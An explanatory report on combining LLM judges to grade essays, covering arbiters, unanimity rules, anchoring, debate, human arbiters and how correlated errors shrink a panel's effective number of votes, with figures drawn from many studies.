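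Simulated annotators gave better-calibrated confidence than the model's own stated confidence, but perhaps not because they resembled real people. Jung and colleagues got at least three-quarters of the improvement even when they gave GPT-4 examples with random preferences, so most of the benefit seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging the results. That can reveal when a model's verdict is unstable, but a model that misses a misread source under every prompt will still be confident.

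On essays, even the probabilities from purpose-built classifiers were about as poor as guessing at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* measured how often a correct verdict had a higher confidence than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. On six sets of dialogues and answers, the figure was 57–70% for Jev and 60–78% for the Decider. On the ELLIPSE essays, it was 49% and 52%. A cascade that sent Jev's least confident verdicts on those essays to an LLM judge had to spend 99.8% of the LLM judge's cost to match its accuracy.

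A second judge can expose a confident mistake if it doesn't make the same one. In the car-free essay, the evidence judge flagged the misread statistic, which no measure of the style judge's confidence would have revealed. But disagreement may mean either that one judge is wrong or that competent readers differ on the text, and this ambiguity affects the cost of review.

Lail's method is meant to separate uncertainty caused by the judge's ignorance from uncertainty caused by real disagreement among experts, and to escalate items based only on the first. On 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people, it removed 83% more error than escalating by total uncertainty with the same number of expert labels. A much simpler rule, escalating the items with the fewest labels first, did about as well. When trained readers disagree about an essay, another opinion may settle the grade without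 making it more correct.

### Requiring unanimity

The strictest threshold for pass/fail verdicts is to accept a text only if every judge passes it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested this rule on database queries, not prose. Six open models each wrote a query for each of 82 tasks, then judged all 492 queries. The researchers formed every possible panel of one to six judges. They determined which queries were correct by running each one on ten databases rather than relying on human opinion.

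Some single judges accepted nearly all the correct queries but also more than 60% of the incorrect ones. The best panels of two or three accepted somewhat fewer incorrect queries and still accepted most of the correct ones. Panels of four or five accepted few incorrect queries but rejected many more correct ones. Results varied a lot among panels of the same size, and panels with weaker models tended to do worse. The figures for incorrect queries are based on relatively few examples, because most of the six models wrote correct queries for almost every task.

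Requiring every judge to pass a piece of work stops more bad work than a single judge would, but it also holds back more good work. If five judges each pass 95% of good work and 50% of bad work, and their errors are unrelated, all five pass 77% of the good work and 3% of the bad. Shared errors let more bad work through, and the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests how much judges can overlap.

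Judges can all pass an essay and still disagree about its grade, since scores of 5 and 9 both pass. How a dissent is handled also matters more for an essay than for a database query, which a programmer can rewrite. If one judge's fail were enough to fail the student, every added judge would make the exam harder to pass. A dissent should therefore send the essay to a reviewer, and the grade should stay open until the review is finished.

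## What does an arbiter add?

An arbiter rules only on texts that the first judges disagree about, so its value depends on how often they disagree and how often the arbiter is then right. The most direct test of using an arbiter used short factual answers, which are much easier to grade than essays.

### A third judge for disputed answers

Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, had five language models each answer 300 questions from each of five question-answering datasets, for a total of 7,500 answers. They then graded the answers pass/fail:

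1. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each received the question, the answer and a reference answer, and returned True or False with a brief explanation.
2. If they agreed, their verdict stood.
3. If they disagreed, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the answer independently, and its vote decided.

Three graduate students also marked the answers, and their majority verdict served as the ground truth. The students agreed with one another at least 96% of the time in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and dataset. Human essay graders rarely agree that often.

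The table shows kappa with the human majority, averaged over four of the answering models.

| Dataset | Llama alone | Mistral alone | GPT-3.5 alone | Two judges and arbiter | Sent to arbiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9% |
| HotpotQA | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 7% |
| Natural Questions | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 15% |
| TriviaQA | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 18% |

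The arbiter ruled on 1,318 of the 7,500 answers (17.6%), at a total cost of about $0.59. This share ranged from 4.7% to 44.3% across datasets and was highest on FreshQA, the fifth dataset, which includes questions about recent events. Judges often accepted wrong answers there. One accepted January 1, 2023 as the date of a football game, although the reference answer was November 24, 2024.

A stronger arbiter didn't reliably improve the results. Badshah and Sajjad replaced the GPT-3.5 arbiter with a DeepSeek model and measured macro-F1, which gives correct and incorrect answers equal weight. It rose from 0.887 to 0.912 on one set of TriviaQA answers, hardly changed on a FreshQA set (0.917 to 0.914), and fell from 0.984 to 0.963 on a HotpotQA set. But GPT-4o, judging alone, scored lower than the original panel on the same TriviaQA and HotpotQA answers (0.784 and 0.946).

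These results depend on the reference answers. Without them, Llama's macro-F1 as a judge fell from 0.977 to 0.566 on one set of HotpotQA answers. Its score barely changed on TriviaQA, perhaps because Llama could already answer those questions. An essay has no reference answer, so the high kappas are a poor guide to how well the same design would grade essays.

When GPT-3.5 was not asked to explain its verdicts, its kappa with the human annotators fell from 0.95 to 0.72, and 13% of its verdicts changed between repeated runs.

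### When is the third vote unnecessary?

For pass/fail verdicts, this procedure always gives the same result as a majority vote of the same three judges. A third vote can affect the result only when the first two judges disagree, and that is when the procedure calls the arbiter. At a disagreement rate of 17.6%, this reduces the average number of calls per answer from 3 to 2.18.

Badshah and Sajjad nevertheless report some differences between the two methods. On Mixtral's TriviaQA answers, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.90 and the arbiter design 0.76. They attribute the gap to cases where both the primary judges and the arbiter were wrong, but those errors would affect the majority vote equally. The two figures must come from different verdicts or from a mistake in the calculations.

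The shortcut fails for grades, because a third score can change the result even when the first two are close. Here the disagreement threshold is 2, and the arbiter's score is final:

| First two scores | Third judge's score | Basic design | Mean of three | Median of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 9 | 6.5 (third judge not used) | 7.33 | 7 |
| 6 and 7 | 2 | 6.5 (third judge not used) | 5 | 6 |
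| 4 and 8 | 5 | 5 | 5.67 | 5 |
| 4 and 8 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 8 |

As the last row shows, a pass/fail arbiter has to side with one of the first two judges, but an arbiter giving a grade can grade higher or lower than both.

The shortcut does work for grades if the panel uses the median and sends every unequal pair of scores to the third judge, because two identical scores fix the median whatever the third score is. But in the invented sample of 200 essays used earlier to choose a threshold, the first two judges gave identical scores to only 70, so the third judge would have to read the other 130 (65%). If the panel instead uses a higher threshold t and averages any two scores that differ by no more than t, the grade is within t/2 of the three-judge median, because that median never lies outside the range of the first two scores.

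### How accurate does the arbiter have to be?

Two pass/fail judges can both be right, both be wrong, or disagree. The panel is right in the first case, wrong in the second, and depends on the arbiter in the third:

accuracy = P(both right) + P(disagree) × P(arbiter right given disagreement)

Suppose each judge is right on 80% of texts and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Then:

P(both right) = 0.8² + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.704

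P(both wrong) = 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.104

P(disagree) = 1 − 0.704 − 0.104 = 0.192

| Arbiter's accuracy on disputed texts | Panel's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80.0% |
| 80% | 85.8% |
| 100% | 89.6% |

An arbiter that is right on half the disputes leaves the panel no more accurate than either judge alone. Even a perfect arbiter can't correct the errors on the 10.4% of texts that both judges get wrong, so the panel's accuracy can't exceed 89.6%. If the correlation between the judges' errors were 0.8 instead of 0.4, that limit would fall to 83.2%. The section "How many independent opinions does a panel contain?" covers how strongly LLM judges' errors are correlated in practice.

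An arbiter that is right on 80% of all texts will probably do worse on the disputed ones, since those tend to be harder. Suppose it is as accurate as each of the first two judges, and its errors correlate with each of theirs as strongly as theirs do with each other. If the difficulty of the texts follows a beta distribution, a common modelling assumption, the arbiter will be right on about 63% of disputes. The panel's accuracy will then be 82.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points higher than a single judge's.

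An arbiter must be more accurate to be useful when one of the first judges is much better than the other. Suppose the two judges are right on 90% and 70% of texts, with independent errors. They disagree on 34% of texts, and the better judge is right in 79% of those disputes. If the arbiter is right in only 70% of them, the panel is right on 86.8% of texts, so the school would do better to use the 90% judge alone.

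When the two judges disagree on a grade, both can be wrong, and the arbiter may still find the right one. But in the sample of 200 essays, a threshold of 2 sent only 10 of the 27 wrong grades to review, so even a perfect arbiter would reduce the share of wrong grades from 13.5% to just 8.5%.

Judges can make the same error on real essays, and these errors never reach an arbiter because the judges agree. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* examined 12 ELLIPSE ratings, mostly for grammar, where Jev was confident but wrongly gave the lowest level. All five judges in the comparison gave that same wrong level on 10 of them.

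### Should the arbiter see the first judges' verdicts?

An arbiter can score a text blind or first read what the other judges wrote. Reading their reasons can keep it from missing a problem that one of them caught. In the car-free essay, the arbiter would know from the evidence judge's note about the misread statistic which source to check. But it may also copy a score it would not have given independently.

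*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk. Eight models scored 20 short texts, including summaries and creative writing, on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a supposed earlier score, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average in this condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, but Llama 3.3 70B's fell by only 0.03. The share of Claude's scores that reached the pass mark of 4 fell by 22 percentage points.

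In tests on selected models, the presence of an earlier score affected the new score more than the earlier score's value did. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the overall shift. Some of the shift may have come from calling the text a revision. The earlier scores were all low, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would raise the new score.

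A second test used classification data from industry, with correct labels supplied by people. Showing the judge a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and changed about 10% of correct verdicts to the wrong label. This is a serious problem for an arbiter, whose job is to correct errors.

Reading other judges' verdicts does not always do this much harm. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a "meta-judge" that read several judges' assessments of two chatbot answers, then either picked one assessment or wrote its own. They counted how often its verdict stayed the same after an irrelevant change, such as swapping the order of the answers. The meta-judge was nearly as consistent as a single judge, usually within 2%. However, it was significantly less consistent when it read only two assessments, the number an arbiter would read in the basic design.

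Some panels let the judges revise their scores after reading each other's reasons, an approach known as the Delphi method. *ProofAgent Harness* (2026), a tool for evaluating AI agents, offers this as an option when the range of scores exceeds a threshold. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) used a similar procedure to grade transcripts of oral exams taken by 73 university students. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 each scored every transcript, read the other two models' scores and evidence without knowing which models had written them, and then scored the transcript again. Claude then acted as chair and gave the final grade.

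The models agreed much more after reading the other assessments. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.52 to 0.86 in the first group of students and from 0.65 to 0.90 in the second. Gemini remained the most lenient, but the gap between its scores and Claude's shrank from 3.25 points out of 20 to 1.08 in the first group. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models changed their scores because of evidence, since the models cited the transcripts when making the changes, but the researchers can't rule out anchoring.

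Sharing scores also hides the initial disagreements that a threshold is meant to detect. In the first group, Claude and GPT-5 differed by more than one point on 36% of students before they read each other's assessments. Afterwards, their average difference was at most 0.4 points. A panel that uses this method should therefore save the original scores and use them to decide which texts need a human reader.

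One compromise is to have the arbiter score the text blind, then read the first judges' reasons with the scores removed. The arbiter could change its score only when a reason points to something it can check in the text or a source. It would still benefit from what the first judges noticed, and comparing its scores before and after would show how much their reasons changed the grade. This method would still need testing on essays, because reasons alone can reveal whether a judge liked the text.

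### Can debate improve a verdict?

In a debate, judges respond to each other's arguments, often over several rounds. *Debate or Vote* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why this may not help. In its model, each agent's belief is like an urn of balls, where each ball stands for a possible answer. Whenever the agent reads another agent's answer, it adds a matching ball.

Suppose 8 of an agent's 10 balls stand for the right answer, and the other agents give that answer 80% of the time. After the agent reads one more answer, the expected share of right balls is:

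0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8

A particular debate can raise or lower the share, but on average the share stays the same. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. In this model, most of the improvement comes from taking a majority vote, which doesn't require a debate.

The result depends on the agents giving right and wrong answers equal weight. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that debate can help if agents also report their confidence and are more confident when they are right. Starting with more varied answers can also help, because at least one agent is then more likely to have the right one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a competing theory in which debate beats a majority vote under certain conditions. All this work concerns questions with right answers. For an essay, debate seems most likely to help when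 a judge can point to a fault that the others can verify, and least likely when the judges differ only in taste.

Experiments on chatbot answers have mostly gone against debate. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with panels that vote without discussion. For each of 650 questions, judges compared every pair of six answers in both orders. The answers came from six models of very different ability in the easy set, and from a single model in the hard set. The table shows how often the verdict changed with the order, so lower is better.

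| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Panel of those three models | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Panel of those three models | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B in debate | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B in debate | 26.1% | 51.8% |

The panels were slightly more consistent than their best members. Debate made the judges much less consistent in three of four cases. The exception was Qwen3-30B, but the figures for it alone match those that Feng and colleagues report for judges told to give a verdict without explaining it. Since debating agents explain their verdicts, it is fairer to compare them with a single judge that does the same. When Qwen3-30B explained its verdicts, it was inconsistent on only 41.3% of the hard pairs, so it did better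 alone than in debate.

The debates differed from the panels in their models as well as in letting the judges talk to each other. Each panel had three different models, while each debate had one model playing three roles, such as critic and psychologist. A debate among different models might have done better. The table measures consistency rather than accuracy, but across 13 models, the more consistent judges tended to make fewer errors on questions with known correct preferences.

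In one debate transcript from Feng and colleagues, the agents compared two answers about tektites, glassy stones formed by meteorite impacts. The first agent wrongly said that no evidence linked tektites to the Chicxulub impact. The other two accepted this without checking and built their arguments on it, and the group chose the worse answer. Feng and colleagues describe this as both anchoring on the first argument and persuasion by a confident tone.

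Ma and colleagues also found that debate made judges less consistent. Their judge gave a verdict, then received a response from a critic instructed to offer a different view. On MT-Bench, 82% of DeepSeek-V3's verdicts stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped. After one round of debate, only 72% did, and further rounds did not restore consistency. Ma and colleagues interpret this as debate amplifying bias, but a critic's objections could also lower consistency by making verdicts more random, without increasing bias.

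The choice of critic made a large difference to consistency. When the two answers were swapped, GPT-4o-mini kept the same verdict 79% of the time on its own and 67% after debating another copy of itself. With a critic modified so that answer order couldn't affect it, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict 82% of the time after one round of debate and 83% after three.

### Roundtable Essay Scoring

The results on student essays are more favourable to discussion, though it is hard to isolate what discussion contributed. Jang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents at the Roundtable*, tested a method called Roundtable Essay Scoring on a sample of ASAP essays. It works in five steps:

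1. The model invents four evaluators suited to the assignment and the student's level, such as a middle-school teacher for an eighth-grade essay.
2. Each evaluator writes its own rubric with three traits.
3. Each evaluator independently writes its reasons, then scores the essay on its three traits.
4. The model writes a discussion in which the evaluators defend and challenge the assessments.
5. A moderator weighs the arguments and gives the final score.

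| Method | QWK, GPT-4.1-mini | QWK, Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| One judge that gives reasons, then a score | 0.364 | 0.370 |
| Separate trait scores from a human-designed rubric | 0.412 | 0.304 |
| Roundtable Essay Scoring | 0.483 | 0.499 |

Without the discussion and moderator, the average QWK for GPT-4.1-mini was about 0.44, so the two steps together added about 0.04. The gain was largest on one set of essays, where QWK rose from 0.281 to 0.415, and another set showed no gain. Jang and colleagues did not test the two steps separately. The moderator alone may account for the improvement, since the orchestrator in *MAGIC* beat plain averaging without any debate.

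The number of traits seems to have mattered more than the discussion. Increasing the traits from 4 to 12 raised QWK by 22.9%, while adding the discussion and moderator raised it by about 10%. The discussion is also less independent than the name "roundtable" suggests, because one model writes all the evaluators' parts in a single response. Even the best result is well below 0.70, the common minimum for using automated scores. Jang and colleagues advise against using the system for educational decisions without human oversight.

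*MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a debate in which only the final judge gives a score, so the judge has no proposed score for the essay to anchor on. For each trait, an advocate describes the essay's strengths and a skeptic replies with its weaknesses. The judge then reads both arguments, along with similar essays that people have already scored, ideally one for each point on the scale.

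With GPT-5, the method reached a QWK of 0.75 for ideas on one set of ASAP essays and 0.67 on another, compared with 0.69 and 0.53 between human raters. It did poorly on conventions such as spelling and punctuation, reaching 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.57 between human raters. Debating an essay's strengths and weaknesses is probably a poor way to count small errors. Keramati and colleagues say that the scored examples improved calibration and the debate improved judgements of higher-level traits. A school copying the method will therefore also need human-scored essays.

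### When the arbiter is a person

A human arbiter may notice faults that every LLM judge misses, but the grade can then depend on who the arbiter is. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that three official examiners scored 1, 7 and 8. The candidate had reached the right conclusions but had not named the section of law that supported them. The grading rules could be read as treating this omission as either decisive or minor. If one of these examiners had been the arbiter, the final score could have been as low as 1 or as high as 8.

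Three LLM judges all noticed the missing section number and gave similar scores, closer to those of the two generous examiners. A rule that refers answers to a person when the judges' scores are far apart would not have referred this one. An exam board could resolve this kind of dispute better by clarifying the marking rule than by adding another reader, and would then need to apply the clarification to every candidate who made the same omission.

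Human arbiters are also prone to anchoring, which is a good reason to have them score blind first. But Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which seeing another score helped human raters calibrate their judgements when individual ratings were noisy. That benefit depends on the earlier score being informative, unlike the random scores in their own experiment.

A person should be involved when a score is close to the pass mark, even if the panel's judges agree. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between human and AI total scores on handwritten university exams, but the AI scores averaged 0.68 marks higher. That difference is enough to change the grade of a student near a boundary, so the study recommends against letting AI replace the instructor in those cases.

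## How many independent opinions does a panel contain?

A vote among nine judges can be far more accurate than any single judge if their mistakes are unrelated, but it is no more accurate than one judge if they always make the same mistakes. Real panels fall between these extremes, and researchers have measured where by checking which items each judge gets wrong. Nearly all of these measurements come from short tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, not from essays.

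### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups that choose by majority vote between two answers, one of which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists two kinds of assumption about the voters, competence and independence. In the simplest version, every voter has the same chance p of being right, and one voter's mistakes are unrelated to another's.

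If independent voters are each right more than half the time, a larger group is more likely to reach the correct majority, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. Nine voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding voters makes the group worse if each is right less than half the time. With nine voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is correct only 27% of the time.

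Judges are independent only if one judge's error about a text does not make the others more likely to be wrong about it. Two judges that never see each other's scores are still not independent if the same fluent style misleads both.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that competence and independence are fundamentally in tension. This could apply to LLM judges because developers train them on much of the same text, which may give them the same knowledge and misconceptions.

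### Counting effective votes

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. For a panel, that smaller number is the effective number of votes.

Suppose the errors of k judges each have a variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of r. The variance of their average error is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

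variance of the average = [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] / k² = σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

effective number of votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

As k grows, this approaches 1/r. If r is 0.4, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent judges. The table shows how correlation affects the accuracy of a majority vote when each judge is right 70% of the time. The correlated column assumes that the difficulty of the texts follows a beta distribution, as in the earlier calculation of an arbiter's accuracy.

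| Judges | Majority right if independent | Majority right if r = 0.4 | Effective votes if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% | 1 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 72.2% | 1.67 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 72.9% | 1.92 |
| 9 | 90.1% | 73.6% | 2.14 |

The effective number of votes is calculated from correlations, which ignore each judge's average error. It therefore does not reveal when all the judges grade too harshly, as the 12 judges in Sunkavalli's audit did.

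### Nine judges and a simulated panel

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli measured r for a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. On the MNLI and SNLI datasets, each judge read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. On AlphaNLI, each judge chose the more likely explanation of what happened between two events. Each dataset supplied 1,000 items with 100 human labels each, and the most common label counted as correct.

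On MNLI, the nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. The first five judges would have supplied about 90% of that. Kohli estimated that ten human labels drawn at random were worth more, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes depending on the dataset.

To find out how much the overlap reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same judges but independent errors. Kohli first measured how often each judge gave each answer when a particular answer was correct, separately for easy, medium and hard items, using disagreement among the 100 people as the measure of difficulty. The simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from those frequencies, independently of the other votes, and took the majority. Repeating this 10,000 times per item gave the accuracy the panel would have had if item difficulty were the only thing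 its judges shared.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Actual panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last row comes from a separate test in which the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers. The panel beat its best member on MNLI by two items in 1,000 and lost to it on the other three datasets.

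Some of the 22-point shortfall on MNLI may reflect the way Kohli defined difficulty and error. An item that people find easy can still be hard for language models, and three levels of difficulty can't capture that. With ten levels, difficulty explained 13.5% of the shortfall instead of 6.8%. Many of the answers counted as errors had also been given by a sizeable minority of people. On the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, an average of 35% of the human raters had agreed with the panel's answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain everything, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

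### How much is a unanimous verdict worth?

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). If judges of the same ability had made their errors independently, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

Disagreement was still a useful warning, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the 681 items with a dissenting vote. Sending all of these items to an arbiter would have flagged about 251 of the panel's 280 wrong verdicts (90%), but also 60% of its correct ones. A two-judge panel would flag fewer items and miss more errors.

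### Can better aggregation recover the lost votes?

A majority vote treats all judges alike, so Kohli tried other ways of combining their votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's error pattern from how the votes agree and disagree, without using the correct answers. Another method weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. Dawid–Skene produced the better of these two methods' best results, raising accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5% and closing about 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel. On MNLI it did worse than a plain vote. A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%, so Kohli set it aside as unstable.

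Some of the panel's loss on SNLI came from letting weaker judges outvote a much better one. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap, although identifying that judge requires labelled items, as accuracy weighting does. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges and not in the method of combining them. That is true of the items that every judge gets wrong in the same way, but giving all the weight to one judge is also a method of combining votes.

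### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

Earlier evidence suggested that using models from different developers doesn't remove the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the three wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

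Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to grading written work. They subtracted their own ratings of 450 résumé–job pairs from the models' ratings and correlated the differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65, which would limit a panel to about 1.5 effective votes.

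Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared somewhat more errors on the multiple-choice questions. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. This fits the tension that Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, and it means that a school that buys the best model from each company may get a less diverse panel than it hoped for.

Kohli's panel showed the same thing. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors each combined models from different developers. Errors were most similar between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

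Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the answer options or raising the temperature also made little difference, leaving the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94, perhaps because their reasoning led them to the same mistakes. Kohli did not try personas or different rubrics.

### Repeated votes from one model

Calling one model several times creates even more overlap. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built panels by sampling the same judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. The judges picked the better of two answers on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to be difficult for LLM judges. Errors across repeated calls correlated at 0.94–0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for the MiniMax models. By the formula, five calls are worth about 1.04 independent votes from a Qwen3 model and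 1.34 from a MiniMax one.

Accuracy changed little as the panels grew. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because its single-vote accuracy was below 50%, five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%.

Yang and colleagues then tested whether the correlation could predict a panel's accuracy, using the same beta distribution as the table above. Predictions that assumed independence were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs. Including the correlation reduced these errors to 0.8 and 0.4 points. An exam board could estimate r from a small trial and predict whether extra votes would be worth paying for. Panels that mixed models from different families were also less accurate than independence would predict.

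### Thirty-two judges and three different answers

The effective number of votes depends on what the panel is meant to reproduce. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) collected verdicts from 32 models, some much newer than Kohli's, on samples of the same three language datasets. They compared the panel with people in three ways.

| What is compared | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
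|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each judge gives the most common human answer | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| How closely the panel's votes match the spread of human answers | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| How varied the judges' departures from human opinion are | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The first row uses Kohli's formula, and 32 judges do no better on it than nine did. The second row gives the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would match the full spread of human opinion equally well. Suppose that 60% of people choose one answer, 30% a second and 10% a third, and that all 32 judges choose the first. The panel has the most common answer right, but it has missed the disagreement completely. Its squared error is:

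(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.3)² + (0 − 0.1)² = 0.26

For m people chosen at random, the expected squared error is:

(1 − 0.6² − 0.3² − 0.1²) / m = 0.54 / m

The two are equal when m is 2.1. On this item, 32 judges with the right answer represent human opinion about as well as two people would. Adding judges would barely help. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges could raise the figures in the second row only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

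The third row is higher because it measures only variety, not how far the judges are from human opinion. Li and colleagues built an example in which a panel became 14% more varied while its squared error rose by 25%. A school that needs the right grade should look at the first kind of measure. The second kind matters if the school wants the panel to show how divided human readers would be. High variety alone wouldn't make the panel useful for either purpose.

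The figures were lower for a different set of 32 judges on 1,000 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. That panel was equivalent to 1.68 independent votes on the first measure, 1.49 on the second and 2.84 on the third.

### Choosing members by their errors

Li and colleagues also examined every possible panel of five and seven judges. Replacing one or two of the five most accurate judges with weaker ones often gave a better panel. The table gives accuracy against the most common human answer.

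| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 32 judges | 66.0% | 81.2% | 90.6% |
| Best single judge | 72.0% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Vote of all 32 | 68.6% | 86.5% | 93.0% |
| Vote of the five most accurate | 73.3% | 86.9% | 93.8% |
| Best vote after swapping up to two of those five | 74.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% |

On SNLI, the best swap replaced Claude Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max, which ranked second and fourth in accuracy, with GPT-5.4, which ranked 21st, and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked last. The strong judges made many of the same mistakes, so removing two of them did little harm, and the weaker ones were sometimes right when the others were wrong.

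The same method can search for the most varied panel among those with higher accuracy. Across the three language datasets and the toxicity comments, this replaced judges ranked between first and sixth with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The swaps raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and the variety measure by 25% to 56%.

These gains are probably overstated. Li and colleagues chose the swaps from thousands of candidate panels and scored them on the same items, so some of the chosen panels scored well by chance. When they replaced six of the 32 models and used nearly all the items in the three language datasets, swapping judges to make the panel as varied as possible raised accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.26 points. On a smaller sample, the five most accurate judges already formed the most accurate panel on MNLI. A fair test would use one set of labelled items to choose the members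 and another to score the panel.

Kohli's results also show why a judge's accuracy is not enough to decide whether it belongs on a panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as accurate as the average member, but removing it raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, more than removing any other judge did. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three often outvoted the rest. Removing Llama 4 Scout, which was slightly less accurate than Gemini, reduced the panel's number of effective votes more than removing any other judge did.

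### Why some panels win anyway

Studies that report gains from panels often compare the panel with its average member, which is much easier to beat than its best one. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI and the panel scored 72.0%, a clear gain over the average judge but almost none over the best. In the study by Li and colleagues, the vote of all 32 judges beat the average judge on all three language datasets but beat the best judge only on SNLI.

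The best judge is also hard to identify in advance. Grok 4.6 was the least accurate of the 32 judges on MNLI and the most accurate on AlphaNLI. Without human-scored essays, a school can't know which judge to trust, and a panel protects it from choosing a bad one. If the school has scored essays, it can choose a judge, and should compare the panel with the one it would pick.

A panel can beat its best member even when it has few effective votes. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), seven models checked whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as that a laptop stand was silver. Each model used three different prompts, making 21 judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Yet the majority verdict matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, more often than any single judge. An expert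 checked 100 unanimous verdicts and overturned none.

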